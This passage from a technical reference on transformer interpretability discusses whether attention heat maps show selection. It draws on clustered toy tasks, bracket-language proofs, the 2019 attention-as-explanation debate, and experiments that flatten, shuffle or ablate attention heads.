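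With three bits, the construction fails because the candidates 101 and 110 always get the same logit. Both have the same two neighbours in their cluster, 100 and 111. A value matrix that also counted clues two bits away would separate the two candidates.

For the main heat map's setting of eight bits, with $\beta = 1$ and $\omega = 0.5$, the averages are:

| Candidate | How many there are | Average logit | Supporting tokens out of 256 |
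|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.175 | 44.9 |
| Right cluster, 1 bit away | 7 | 0.065 | 16.6 |
| Right cluster, 2 bits away | 21 | 0.076 | 19.3 |
| Right cluster, 3 bits away | 35 | 0.044 | 11.2 |
| Right cluster, 4 or more bits away | 64 | at most 0.027 | at most 7.0 |
| Wrong cluster | 128 | 0.014 | 3.5 |

Even at the default context length of 256, the right answer has more than twice the support of its nearest rival. By an approximate calculation, some rival catches up in about one context in a thousand, so this model would be right about 99.9% of the time without any selection by attention. The default embeddings have 256 entries, just enough for 256 vectors at right angles to one another.

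Now suppose a head with the same value matrix did select, giving each token in the right cluster ten times the weight of any token outside it. The logits of all the candidates in that cluster would rise by the same factor, so their order would not change. The selection could change the model's answer only if a candidate from the wrong cluster would otherwise have had the highest logit, which would happen in fewer than one in a hundred million contexts. The model's attention map would show a clear block, but the block would have almost no bearing on its accuracy.

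Norm-based analysis wouldn't reveal how the value matrix separates the clusters. Each value vector is the sum of seven embeddings at right angles to one another, so all the value vectors have length $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. With flat attention, a map of weighted lengths would be as uniform as a map of weights. The value matrix points the clusters' vectors in different directions, and only a map of contributions to the logits would show this.

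One could object that training minimises the loss and not the error rate, and that the loss also depends on how confident the model is. Flat attention can do nearly as well as possible by this standard too, with a different value matrix:

$$W_V = L \sum_{y}\sum_{t} \log p(t \mid y)\; W_E(y)\, W_E(t)^T$$

With flat attention, the logit of $y$ is then the sum of $\log p(t_l \mid y)$ over the context. Because all tokens except the last are independent draws from $p$ and all answers are equally likely at the outset, the softmax of these logits gives the exact probability of each answer, apart from a small error in the treatment of the last token. Non-flat attention could improve on this only by using the guarantee that the last token is a clue.

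This value matrix also contains the clusters. A token adds 2.55 more to the logit of a candidate one bit away in its own cluster than to the logit of a candidate in the other cluster. The difference falls to 1.68 at two bits, 0.96 at three, 0.46 at four, and less than 0.2 beyond that. The boundary that Jiang and colleagues looked for in the attention weights can therefore lie entirely in the value matrix.

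This doesn't show that training finds such a solution. If the value matrix had the form of equation 5.1 while attention was still flat, the gradient would push attention towards blocks on average, as the earlier calculation showed. The trained models may well have real blocks, but solving the clustered task doesn't require them, so good performance is no evidence that a model selects by attention.

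### Bracket languages

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved a similar result for a task with more structure and also examined trained networks. Their networks learned to continue strings containing several types of brackets. The string "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" is not, because the brackets cross. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to know the type of the most recent unmatched open bracket.

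A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each open bracket to the top and removing it when the matching close bracket arrives. The natural attention pattern would be for each position to attend to the last unmatched open bracket. Earlier work had reported heads with this pattern, and a mathematical construction by other researchers had made it look like the expected solution.

#### Why matched brackets must cancel

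Wen and colleagues analysed transformers with two layers. They assumed that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, where depth is the number of brackets still open at that point. This leaves the second layer with an easy job and rules out many complicated solutions. Even so, they found that a network can predict perfectly with a great variety of attention patterns. What it has to satisfy is a balance condition:

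$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^T\, W_K^T W_Q\, (e_1 - e_2) = 0$$

Here $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first layer's outputs for a matching pair, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are its outputs for any two closing brackets used as queries. The difference between the scores of an open bracket and its matching closing bracket must be the same for every such query.

A network that is right at every length has to make the contributions of two matched brackets cancel exactly, because a matched pair has no bearing on what comes next. Inserting the same matched pair into a prefix a thousand times doesn't change the correct continuation. If the two contributions didn't cancel, however, their sum would grow with every copy. The normalization step after attention rescales the total to a fixed length, so the contribution of everything else would shrink towards zero. Eventually the network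 would lose the type of the last unmatched bracket, which it needs.

For this to happen, the two value vectors must point in opposite directions (once the normalization has subtracted their means), and their weighted lengths must be equal:

$$a_{\text{open}}\,\|v_{\text{open}}\| = a_{\text{close}}\,\|v_{\text{close}}\|$$

If the open bracket's vector is twice as long, its partner must get twice the weight. The lengths don't depend on the query, so the ratio of the weights can't either. This is the balance condition. It constrains attention weights and value vectors together, and the weights by themselves can still vary a lot. Wen and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary if no bracket's value vector becomes zero after the mean subtraction, and sufficient for a suitable construction with a large enough feed-forward network after the attention step.

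Flat attention meets the condition trivially, because all the score differences are zero. In the prefix "[()", flat attention gives the round brackets equal weights, so they cancel in the average if their value vectors are exact opposites. Only the square bracket and a special starting token remain, so the next closing bracket has to be square. The brackets are matched through the value vectors, whereas a stack-like map would suggest that they are matched through attention.

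(The starting token has a purpose. Without it, a prefix and the same prefix written twice would have the same average, and the network couldn't tell them apart.)

Wen and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. Networks whose attention they fixed at uniform reached more than 99% accuracy.

#### What training produces

Ordinary training might still lead to the stack-like solution. To test this, they trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings with two types of brackets, at most four levels deep and shorter than 28 symbols. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. Most of the attention patterns were not stack-like, and they changed with the learning rate, the position information and the random starting point.

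Wen and colleagues trained each architecture from 40 initialisations to measure how much the starting point matters. They compared the second layer's attention patterns by summing the squared differences between corresponding cells.

| Networks | Average variation between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer limited to type and depth | 0.24 |
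| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |

Two standard networks that solve the same task therefore differ almost as much as two random patterns. Each pattern need not be random, however. The random patterns in the comparison spread their weight fairly widely, which keeps the distance between them small. If two heads each put all their weight on one token per row, and never the same token, they would differ by 2 in every row. The figures come from one string, but it contains brackets of every type and depth, and the paper's appendix has results for other strings.

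The value of 0.24 came from limiting the first layer, which made the runs agree closely. Wen and colleagues suspect that this constraint steers training towards similar solutions. But the proof that many patterns work applies to exactly these constrained networks, and changing the learning rate or the form of the first layer's output still gave different patterns. Agreement between runs therefore shows only that one training procedure tends to produce a pattern, not that the task requires it. The model of Jiang and colleagues is also heavily constrained, so the same limit would apply to ten similar maps from ten runs.

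The balance condition was a better guide to behaviour than the appearance of the maps. Wen and colleagues tested networks with the limited first layer on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Networks that violated the condition more tended to do worse. They then penalised networks during training whenever nested matched brackets at the start of a string changed later predictions. The penalty reduced violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The measure of violation combines attention weights with value vectors, so it cannot be calculated from a heat map of attention weights alone.

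Looking at another part of the network in isolation wouldn't show which function the network computes either. Wen and colleagues also prove that, for any one weight matrix in a sufficiently large random transformer, there are, with high probability, two ways of setting entries in the transformer to zero that produce networks computing different functions, even though that matrix is identical in both.

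### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, Jain and Wallace started a public dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, they argued that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Each of their models had a single attention step on top of an encoder, a component that turns words into vectors, and none was a transformer. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. For comparison, they also used an encoder that processes each word separately. The tasks were text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

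With the LSTM, attention agreed only weakly with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each word. On film reviews, their rank correlation averaged 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 with a model that processed each word separately.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and left the rest of the trained network alone. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often barely moved, even if one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction nearly the same. In one negative review, the original weights focused on "waste". An alternative set focused on "was", and the prediction didn't change. In hospital notes from patients with diabetes, however, a few words are decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction considerably.

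Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked whether the weights at least rank the inputs to the attention step by importance. They tested classifiers with five or ten classes, some with one level of attention over words and others with a second level over sentences. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed.

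Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. Yet in their main models, which attended to sentences in the final step, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. They then removed items one after another, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. Ranking the items by gradient instead often changed the decision with fewer removals. For every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

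With recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words before the decision changed. They had to remove fewer with convolutional encoders, which combine each word only with its near neighbours, and far fewer with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking the words by attention also worked about as well as ranking them by gradient. They concluded that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over the vectors of many others. This is the mixing problem again, though their experiments don't show how severe it is in a transformer, where attention layers do the mixing.

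In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) raised two objections to Jain and Wallace. First, a network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights that an experimenter inserts by hand may be ones that no trained network would produce. Second, a model's attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. A two-class model reduces a film review of about 179 words to a single number, and it would be surprising if only one set of 179 weights gave that number.

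They also proposed their own tests, using six of the two-class datasets and the same kind of LSTM. In the first, they trained the model with its attention weights fixed at uniform. The scores below are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
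| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they excluded the datasets in the last two rows from the debate because attention makes so little difference on them.

They trained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. For diabetes notes from patients without the disease, the weights differed a lot between runs, so the alternatives Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

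They then built a stricter adversary by training a complete network to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible. On the IMDb reviews, one such network scored 0.906 with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original attention, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Their results thus confirm part of Jain and Wallace's claim, but the alternative attention patterns were less extreme than those found separately for each text.

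Finally, they gave different attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. With the LSTM's weights, it scored 0.905 on the IMDb reviews, compared with 0.863 for uniform weights and 0.700 for weights from an adversary. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, and the adversary's did not. (On the anemia notes, the adversary's weights were just as useful as the original ones.)

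Later work qualified these results but did not settle the argument. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the trained adversary to question answering and inference between sentences, but couldn't get it to produce different attention. The freedom that Wiegreffe and Pinter found may therefore be partly due to the two-class tasks. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists fixes that the critique prompted, including sparser attention, training attention with human guidance, and the vector lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues. Applied papers still cite both sides. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) accepts attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and tests it by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

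### From rival solutions to one trained model

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two questions: whether some other network could give the same answers with different attention, and whether this network's answers depend on the attention it has.

The uniform baseline and the trained adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter answer the first question, as do the flat solutions for brackets and latent concept association. They refute the argument that a model must be selecting because it solves the task. But they can't show that a particular trained model doesn't select, because it may do so even when other solutions exist.

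Shuffling or deleting attention weights in a trained network addresses the second question. If random shuffles leave nearly all answers unchanged, the exact pattern of weights has little effect on that network's answers for those inputs. Finding one alternative pattern per input that preserves the answer is much weaker evidence. Suppose a review contains "awful" and "dreadful", which have nearly identical value vectors. Moving all the weight from one word to the other changes the map completely but hardly changes the prediction, while moving it from both words to "the" might reverse the prediction. The network depends on attending to one of the two words, but a search that found only the first change would make its attention seem not to matter.

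Some of the objections apply less to the model of Jiang and colleagues. It has no encoder and only one layer, so it most resembles the models in which attention agreed best with other measures of importance. Its task has 256 possible answers, which leaves less room for accidental alternative solutions than a choice between two. The objection from the value matrix still applies.

The trained matrices allow a direct check of that objection. For each token $t$ and candidate $y$, one can compute

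$$W_E(y)^T\, W_V\, W_E(t)$$

which is what the token would add to the candidate's logit if it had all the attention. If a token from one cluster adds nearly the same amount to every candidate in the other, it can't change their order. Filtering it out would then do little for accuracy beyond keeping wrong-cluster candidates from winning. If the amounts vary widely, tokens from the wrong cluster interfere with the choice between the right cluster's candidates, and a head that gives them less weight could be doing useful work.

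## Intervening on attention to test whether the pattern is used

Inspecting the value matrix can show whether filtering out the other cluster would help a model. Testing whether the trained model relies on that filtering requires changing its attention and seeing whether its answers change. The examples below use the two-cluster task of Jiang and colleagues at the default settings, with a head that gives each token in the query's cluster three times the weight of each token outside it. This head puts 0.9 of its weight on the cluster, compared with 0.75 for flat attention. The figures for this head are calculated, not measured on a trained model.

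### Flattening the weights of a trained model

The most direct test has three steps:

1. Run the trained model on new contexts and record its accuracy and the log-probability of the right answer.
2. Set every attention weight to $1/L$, leaving the embeddings and the value matrix as they are.
3. Run the same contexts again and compare.

If the model relies on selection, its accuracy should fall. A fall shows that uneven weights are necessary for this network, given the value matrix it has. It doesn't show that the blocks were the part that mattered, because flattening also removes any preference for particular tokens within a cluster. A narrower change removes only the block:

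$$a'_l = \begin{cases} a_l\, f/A & \text{if } t_l \text{ is in the query's cluster} \\ a_l\,(1-f)/(1-A) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the total weight on the cluster and $f$ is the cluster's share of the context. In the example, this multiplies each weight inside the cluster by 0.83 and each weight outside it by 2.5. If the block matters, this change should reduce accuracy about as much as full flattening does. The opposite change keeps $A$ and makes the weights equal within each cluster. If accuracy does not drop, the block is sufficient for whatever attention contributes.

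Flattening attention might not reduce accuracy at all. With the value matrix from equation 5.1, the model would be right about 99.9% of the time with or without selection. Its confidence would still change, because flattening cuts the logits of every candidate in the right cluster by a sixth, so the log-probability can drop even when the order of those candidates stays the same. To correct for this, the researcher can multiply all logits by a constant before comparing. The constant should be fitted separately for each version of the model, on other contexts.

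A null result also means little if the weights were nearly flat to begin with. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) fixed the attention weights at uniform in six combinations of model and dataset. Mean performance changed by at most 0.36 points, and every confidence interval included zero. But the learned weights had an entropy above 0.998 on a scale where 1 is flat, so the intervention barely changed them. However, entropy is a blunt measure of flatness, since even the head with the three-to-one preference scores 0.987.

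Setting the attention weights to zero is a different intervention because it stops the head from passing on any information. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) compares several replacements for the weights in transformers that forecast time series. On datasets of electricity use and road traffic, performance got slightly worse with zero attention but stayed stable when the head averaged over all tokens. Apparently, combining tokens helped those models slightly, but choosing among them did not.

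In the model of Jiang and colleagues, setting every attention weight to zero would make every logit zero and reduce accuracy to chance, or 1 in 256, whatever the head had learned. Making the last token attend only to itself would reduce accuracy almost as much, since no model can do better than 4.6% from that token alone. These large drops would confirm only that the model needs the context.

### Shuffling the weights among the tokens

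Shuffling keeps the same weights but assigns them to different tokens. When Jain and Wallace did this in their classifiers, predictions often barely changed. In the clustered task, the researcher can shuffle weights either within each cluster or across the whole context. Both shuffles leave attention equally concentrated. If the model depends on cluster selection, only the shuffle across clusters should reduce accuracy. If the shuffle within clusters also reduces accuracy, the model depends on which members of the cluster get the most weight, as it would if it had a general preference for similar tokens.

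Shuffling can hurt a model that doesn't need selection. Suppose a head gives ten tokens a weight of 0.1 each. After a shuffle, the head averages ten random tokens, which may be too few to identify the answer, while flat attention would use all 256. So if shuffling reduces accuracy and flattening doesn't, the model can be harmed by a bad pattern without needing a good one. This matters little for the three-to-one head, because its weights average out noise about as well as equal weights on 229 tokens would.

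Shuffling also creates patterns that the model could never produce. Without position information, all copies of a token in a context get the same weight, but after a shuffle they usually don't. In a deep network, an impossible pattern can pass unusual vectors to later layers, which may respond in ways unrelated to the head's normal function. The one-layer model is safer to experiment on because its logits are a weighted sum, with no later layers to disturb and no other heads to compensate.

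### Retraining with flat attention

Flattening attention in a trained model puts it at a disadvantage because its value matrix was trained with uneven weights. Retraining with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ fixed at zero lets the value matrix adapt to flat attention. This applies the idea of Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline to a transformer. If attention has to filter out the noise, the retrained models should be less accurate than ordinary ones. If they do equally well, flat attention is sufficient for the task, although the ordinary models may still use selection.

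Flat attention fails on some tasks. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trained transformers to retrieve the value (+1 or −1) paired with the key given in the query. Models with ordinary attention solved the task at every size, but models with $W_Q = W_K = 0$ got worse quickly as the task grew. The paper's theory predicts this because the width a flat model needs grows exponentially with task size, but the paper notes that the failure may also partly reflect the difficulty of learning a flat solution. Unlike successful retraining, which shows that a solution exists, failed retraining may only mean that training did not find one.

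In the clustered task, the query doesn't identify one token as the source of the answer, so retraining should succeed there, at least with long contexts.

The key and query matrices have to be set to zero, not frozen at random values. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) found that transformers with frozen random key and query matrices still formed induction heads and performed competitively on language modelling. Something similar could happen in the model of Jiang and colleagues, because its scores also depend on the embeddings, which could adjust to the random matrices during training until the head selected by cluster.

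A compromise is to fix the attention partway through training. The procedure in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) trains the model normally for a period, estimates attention statistics on a set of calibration inputs, replaces the attention weights of chosen heads with fixed patterns, and resumes training. The value and output matrices can still change.

For the clustered task, a researcher could flatten a trained model's attention and then continue training only its value matrix. If accuracy falls at first and then recovers, the trained model relied on its attention pattern, but the task didn't require it. This would be more informative than either result alone, because it would test both whether the network that produced the heat map uses the pattern and whether that same network can learn to do without it.

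### Changing the tokens outside the cluster

One can also test selection by changing the input, keeping every token in the last token's cluster and replacing all the others with random tokens from the same wrong cluster. A model that filters out the wrong cluster should rarely change its answer. But a model with the value matrix from equation 5.1 would also pass this test, even with flat attention, because wrong-cluster tokens can't affect the order of the right cluster's candidates. Stable answers therefore show that the model ignores differences among those tokens, but not where it does so.

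A harder test is to replace the tokens outside the cluster with strong clues to one particular wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues used a related manipulation to explain context hijacking, and found that mixing contexts for different answers can make their transformers misclassify. They didn't use it to test selection, but it could test selection in the clustered task.

A context contains about 64 tokens from the wrong cluster. Suppose the researcher replaces them all with one-bit neighbours of a wrong-cluster answer. The table gives the average support for the two answers with the value matrix from equation 5.1, where each token outside the cluster counts as 1.

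| Attention | Tokens outside the cluster | Support for the right answer | Support for the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-to-one preference | Random | 135 | 3.5 |
| Three-to-one preference | Planted clues | 135 | 64 |
| Flat | Random | 45 | 3.5 |
| Flat | Planted clues | 45 | 64 |

Both heads give the right answer when the tokens outside the cluster are random. When clues are planted, the selective head still answers correctly, but the flat head switches to the planted answer. Any preference stronger than about 1.4 to 1 would prevent the switch.

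Resistance to planted clues doesn't by itself prove selection. With flat attention and the other value matrix from the previous section, which gives nearly exact probabilities, the context would add about 268 points of log-probability to the right answer and about 163 to the planted one, so the model would resist without selecting anything. The decisive test is to run the planted contexts through the trained network twice with the same value matrix, first with its own attention and then with flat attention. If the network resists with its own attention but gives the planted answer with flat attention, then attention was filtering out the planted clues.

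The planted contexts are unlike anything in training, so the result would show what selection can do for the model in difficult contexts. Selection might still give no benefit on ordinary ones. In a deeper model, changing the tokens would also change the attention scores in later layers, so the researcher would have to record the original attention weights and hold them fixed to separate the two effects.

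### Removing a head correctly

Larger models have hundreds of heads, and researchers usually test them by ablating whole heads instead of editing their attention weights. Ablating a head removes its value vectors along with its pattern, so an effect suggests that the model needs the head, but not that it needs the pattern in the heat map. Even the conclusion that the model needs the head can easily be wrong.

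Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined the problem in GPT-2 small. In the main task, which tested copying, the model read four common English words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples, using half to find the heads with the largest effects and the other half to evaluate them.

Huang audited an existing program meant to remove one head's output from GPT-2 and found that it did so at the wrong step. In each layer, GPT-2 places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them. The program set a slice of the result to zero, but by then the slice contained contributions from all the heads. The correct method sets the head's own slice to zero before the multiplication.

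The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057 across the 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The program still produced a ranking, so its output would not have revealed the mistake. Huang also wrote tests to check that the corrected ablation changes only the intended slice.

Measuring accuracy caused a separate problem. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so accuracy could fall, but the model could also become much less confident without changing its answers. On a comparison task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, it scored 0.0%, so accuracy couldn't fall. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), which could rise or fall on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition.

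Huang ablated each head separately and picked the five with the largest effects on the first half of the examples. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. This would reduce a typical probability of 0.44 to about 0.29, which may still be the highest probability the model assigns. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for sets matched by layer. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

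The evidence that these heads were specifically for copying was much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The large effect on copying held up, but the claim of specificity didn't. (In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test, with a p-value of 0.001.)

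Specificity matters because a head can be important for reasons unrelated to the pattern in its heat map. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. Huang also set the heads' outputs to exactly zero, which the model never encountered in training, so part of the effect may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Replacing a head's output with its average over many texts usually disrupts the model less, but Huang didn't run this check.

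### Ablating heads chosen by their attention pattern

Induction heads are the best-known case in which researchers choose heads from their attention maps and then remove them. If a text contains "wolf bus" and later "wolf" again, an induction head attends from the second "wolf" to "bus", which helps the model predict that "bus" comes next. To find such heads, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, fed models a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ tokens twice in a row and computed

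$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\;t+1}$$

Position $N+t$ repeats the token at position $t$, so this is the average attention weight from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. In a map over positions, it is the mean of one diagonal.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used a similar score to choose five heads in each of six models, then replaced the heads' outputs with their averages to measure how much the models depended on them. The test input was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them only in the copy, by attending to the first block. Wang defined the induction gain as the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second.

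Wang also ablated larger groups of heads, called communities, that seemed able to exchange information, judging by their weight matrices. The table shows how much of the gain each ablation removed.

| Model | Five induction heads | Whole community | Community without those five | Other heads, same number as the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 72.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 75.4% | 2.0% |
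| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 102.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 101.3% | 100.5% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 60.0% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 2.9% |

(Above 100%, the model did worse on the copy than on the original block.)

Removing the five heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability, depending on the model, although Wang chose them by the same rule each time. The highest figure, for GPT-Neo, is the least reliable, because removing 32 heads from outside the community also eliminates most of that model's gain. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing random sets of five heads from the same layers destroyed a median of only 0.5%.

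The low figures don't show that the five heads in GPT-2 medium and large contributed nothing. Other heads may already have been doing the same work, or may have started doing it when the five were removed. Kadem and Zheng warn about the second case, in which backup heads make a model look more redundant than it normally is. Comparing the remaining heads' outputs before and after the ablation would help to distinguish these explanations. In GPT-2 small, removing the five heads destroyed 60.8% and removing the rest of the community destroyed 72.9%. These add up to well over 100%, so the two effects overlap and neither percentage can be read as a share of the work.

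The scale also makes some effects look smaller than they are. In GPT-2 medium, the loss on the copy rose from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 0.82 to 0.54. Wang reports this increase of 0.42 nats as 4.7% because the full gain is about 12.4 nats, but Huang found that an increase of almost the same size, 0.412 nats, was far outside the range for random heads. The experiments differ, since Wang removed five heads together and Huang removed one at a time, but readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether an effect is negligible.

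The two studies also each selected five heads in GPT-2 small, with no overlap. Wang's heads, chosen by their attention patterns, are in layers 5 to 7 (counting from 0). Huang's, chosen by their effect on copying, are in layers 0, 1 and 11. Some disagreement is expected because the tasks and ablation methods weren't identical. Still, a head can have the expected attention pattern without being among those whose removal does the most damage.

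In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B use ten labelled examples to tell sequences with a pattern, such as "XHXH", from sequences without one. They reported that removing one induction head barely changed recall, the share of patterned sequences the model recognised, but removing three or more reduced it by about 75 percentage points on the letter tasks.

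The number of heads is uncertain, though. The drops quoted for three heads nearly match those in the paper's table for the top 3% of heads, which is 31 heads, and the paper's conclusion also gives the figures as 1% and 3%. The "one head" that made little difference may therefore have been the top 1%, or about ten heads.

Recall on patterned sequences also overstates how much ability the model lost. When Doan and colleagues removed the top 3% of induction heads, recall on patterned sequences in the "XHXH" task fell by 77 points, while recall on sequences without a pattern rose by 14.5 points. Part of the drop came from the model answering "no pattern" more often. Average recall across the two classes fell by 31 points. Removing random heads together with random neurons had almost no effect on patterned sequences, so the damage was at least specific to the chosen components.

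Bajaj and colleagues found a more gradual decline. They gave eight models a list of 500 random words, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it in the list. In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability fell from 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0014 with ten and 0.0002 with a hundred. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, it stayed between 0.0005 and 0.0007 throughout. Guessing evenly among the 500 words would give 0.002, so the Llama model had hardly any preference for the correct word that ablation could remove.

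Removing random heads made every one of these models except the base version of Gemma *more* likely to continue with the word that had followed before. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some other heads normally suppress this kind of recall. The gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones therefore combines a decrease from the first with an increase from the second, and only a comparison with the intact model can separate them.

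## How synthetic tasks separate selection from its rivals

An ablation in a pretrained language model doesn't show which tokens ought to matter, how often they occurred together in training, or which other heads can take over. A researcher who writes the program that generates the data can determine the first two before training, and can choose a network small enough to determine the third. The program defines the clusters and sets how often each token appears and how much noise surrounds it. Before drawing any map, the researcher can then calculate what the attention weights should be if the model selects the relevant clusters and what they should be if it doesn't.

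The latent concept association task rules out some rival explanations for a block in an attention heat map. Its clues are unordered, so position cannot explain the block. The model has a single layer with a single head, which also rules out averaging over heads and the mixing of tokens in earlier layers.

Frequency remains a rival explanation for any map that sums weights. A head could also learn to favour tokens that often accompany the query, whether or not those tokens help with the task. The cluster that carries the information also accompanies the query, so favouring either relevance or co-occurrence would produce the same blocks in the map. Runs can also differ, whatever the task design.

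### Two groupings with the same statistics

The design below is original to this reference, and its figures are calculations rather than experimental results. It builds a full task from the earlier idea of tokens with a shape and a colour, where only the shape affects the answer.

The vocabulary still has 256 tokens, each a string of eight bits. The first four bits are the token's shape code and the last four its colour code. The leading bit of each code puts the token in one of two shape groups and one of two colour groups. For each training example, the program does the following:

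1. It picks a hidden shape code and a hidden colour code independently, with all 16 codes equally likely for each.
2. It draws a shape code for each context token. With probability $\omega$ this is a clue from the hidden shape's group, chosen by the clustered rule of Jiang and colleagues. Otherwise it is random.
3. It draws the colour codes by the same rule from the hidden colour, independently of the shapes.
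4. It makes both codes of the last token clues, so the query identifies both groups.
5. It asks for the hidden shape.

The model needs a separate output vector for each of the 16 answers but is otherwise the same as before.

Shape and colour are interchangeable until the last step. On average, the query's shape group and its colour group each contain a share $(1+\omega)/2$ of the context. If the heat maps of trained models consistently show stronger blocks by shape than by colour, the answers must cause the difference.

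Gonon and colleagues used a similar principle in Gaussian match-and-copy. All their context tokens follow the same distribution, so only the correlation with the query reveals the right one. They contrast this with an earlier task in which the right token had a different mean from the others. A model could find that token without comparing it to a query, and its heat map would still have a bright cell at that token.

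The table shows what three kinds of head would produce at $\omega = 0.5$. Each entry is the weight on tokens in the query's group divided by the weight on tokens outside it.

| Head | Shape, per occurrence | Colour, per occurrence | Shape, summed | Colour, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat attention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Follows co-occurrence | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Selects by shape, three to one | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

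The head in the second row weights each group in proportion to how often that group appears with the query. Its heat map would look the same as the selective head's when sorted by shape, but not when sorted by colour.

A second set of models is trained on the same contexts, but with the hidden colour as the answer. If the attention heads select task-relevant clusters, the blocks in the heat maps should now match colour instead of shape. If the heads follow co-occurrence, the blocks should not change.

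The useful number for each run is the score contrast $D$ for shape minus that for colour. If relevance has no effect, this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a sign test over runs can rule out co-occurrence as well as chance.

As in the original task, the researcher would have to sort the map by the other shape bits to rule out a general preference for similar codes.

### Sweeping the noise level

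Repeating the experiment at several values of $\omega$ adds a second test, because the accounts predict different curves.

| ω | Summed contrast of a flat head | Share of clues in the context | Share after perfect filtering by shape | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

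With flat attention, the summed contrast rises without limit as the noise disappears, equally for shape and colour, but the contrast per occurrence stays at 1. For a head that follows co-occurrence, the contrast per occurrence also rises without limit as the noise disappears, equally for both groupings.

Selection doesn't predict an exact curve, since nothing in the task fixes how strong the preference should be. But the benefit of filtering by shape is

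$$\frac{2\omega}{1+\omega} - \omega = \frac{\omega(1-\omega)}{1+\omega}$$

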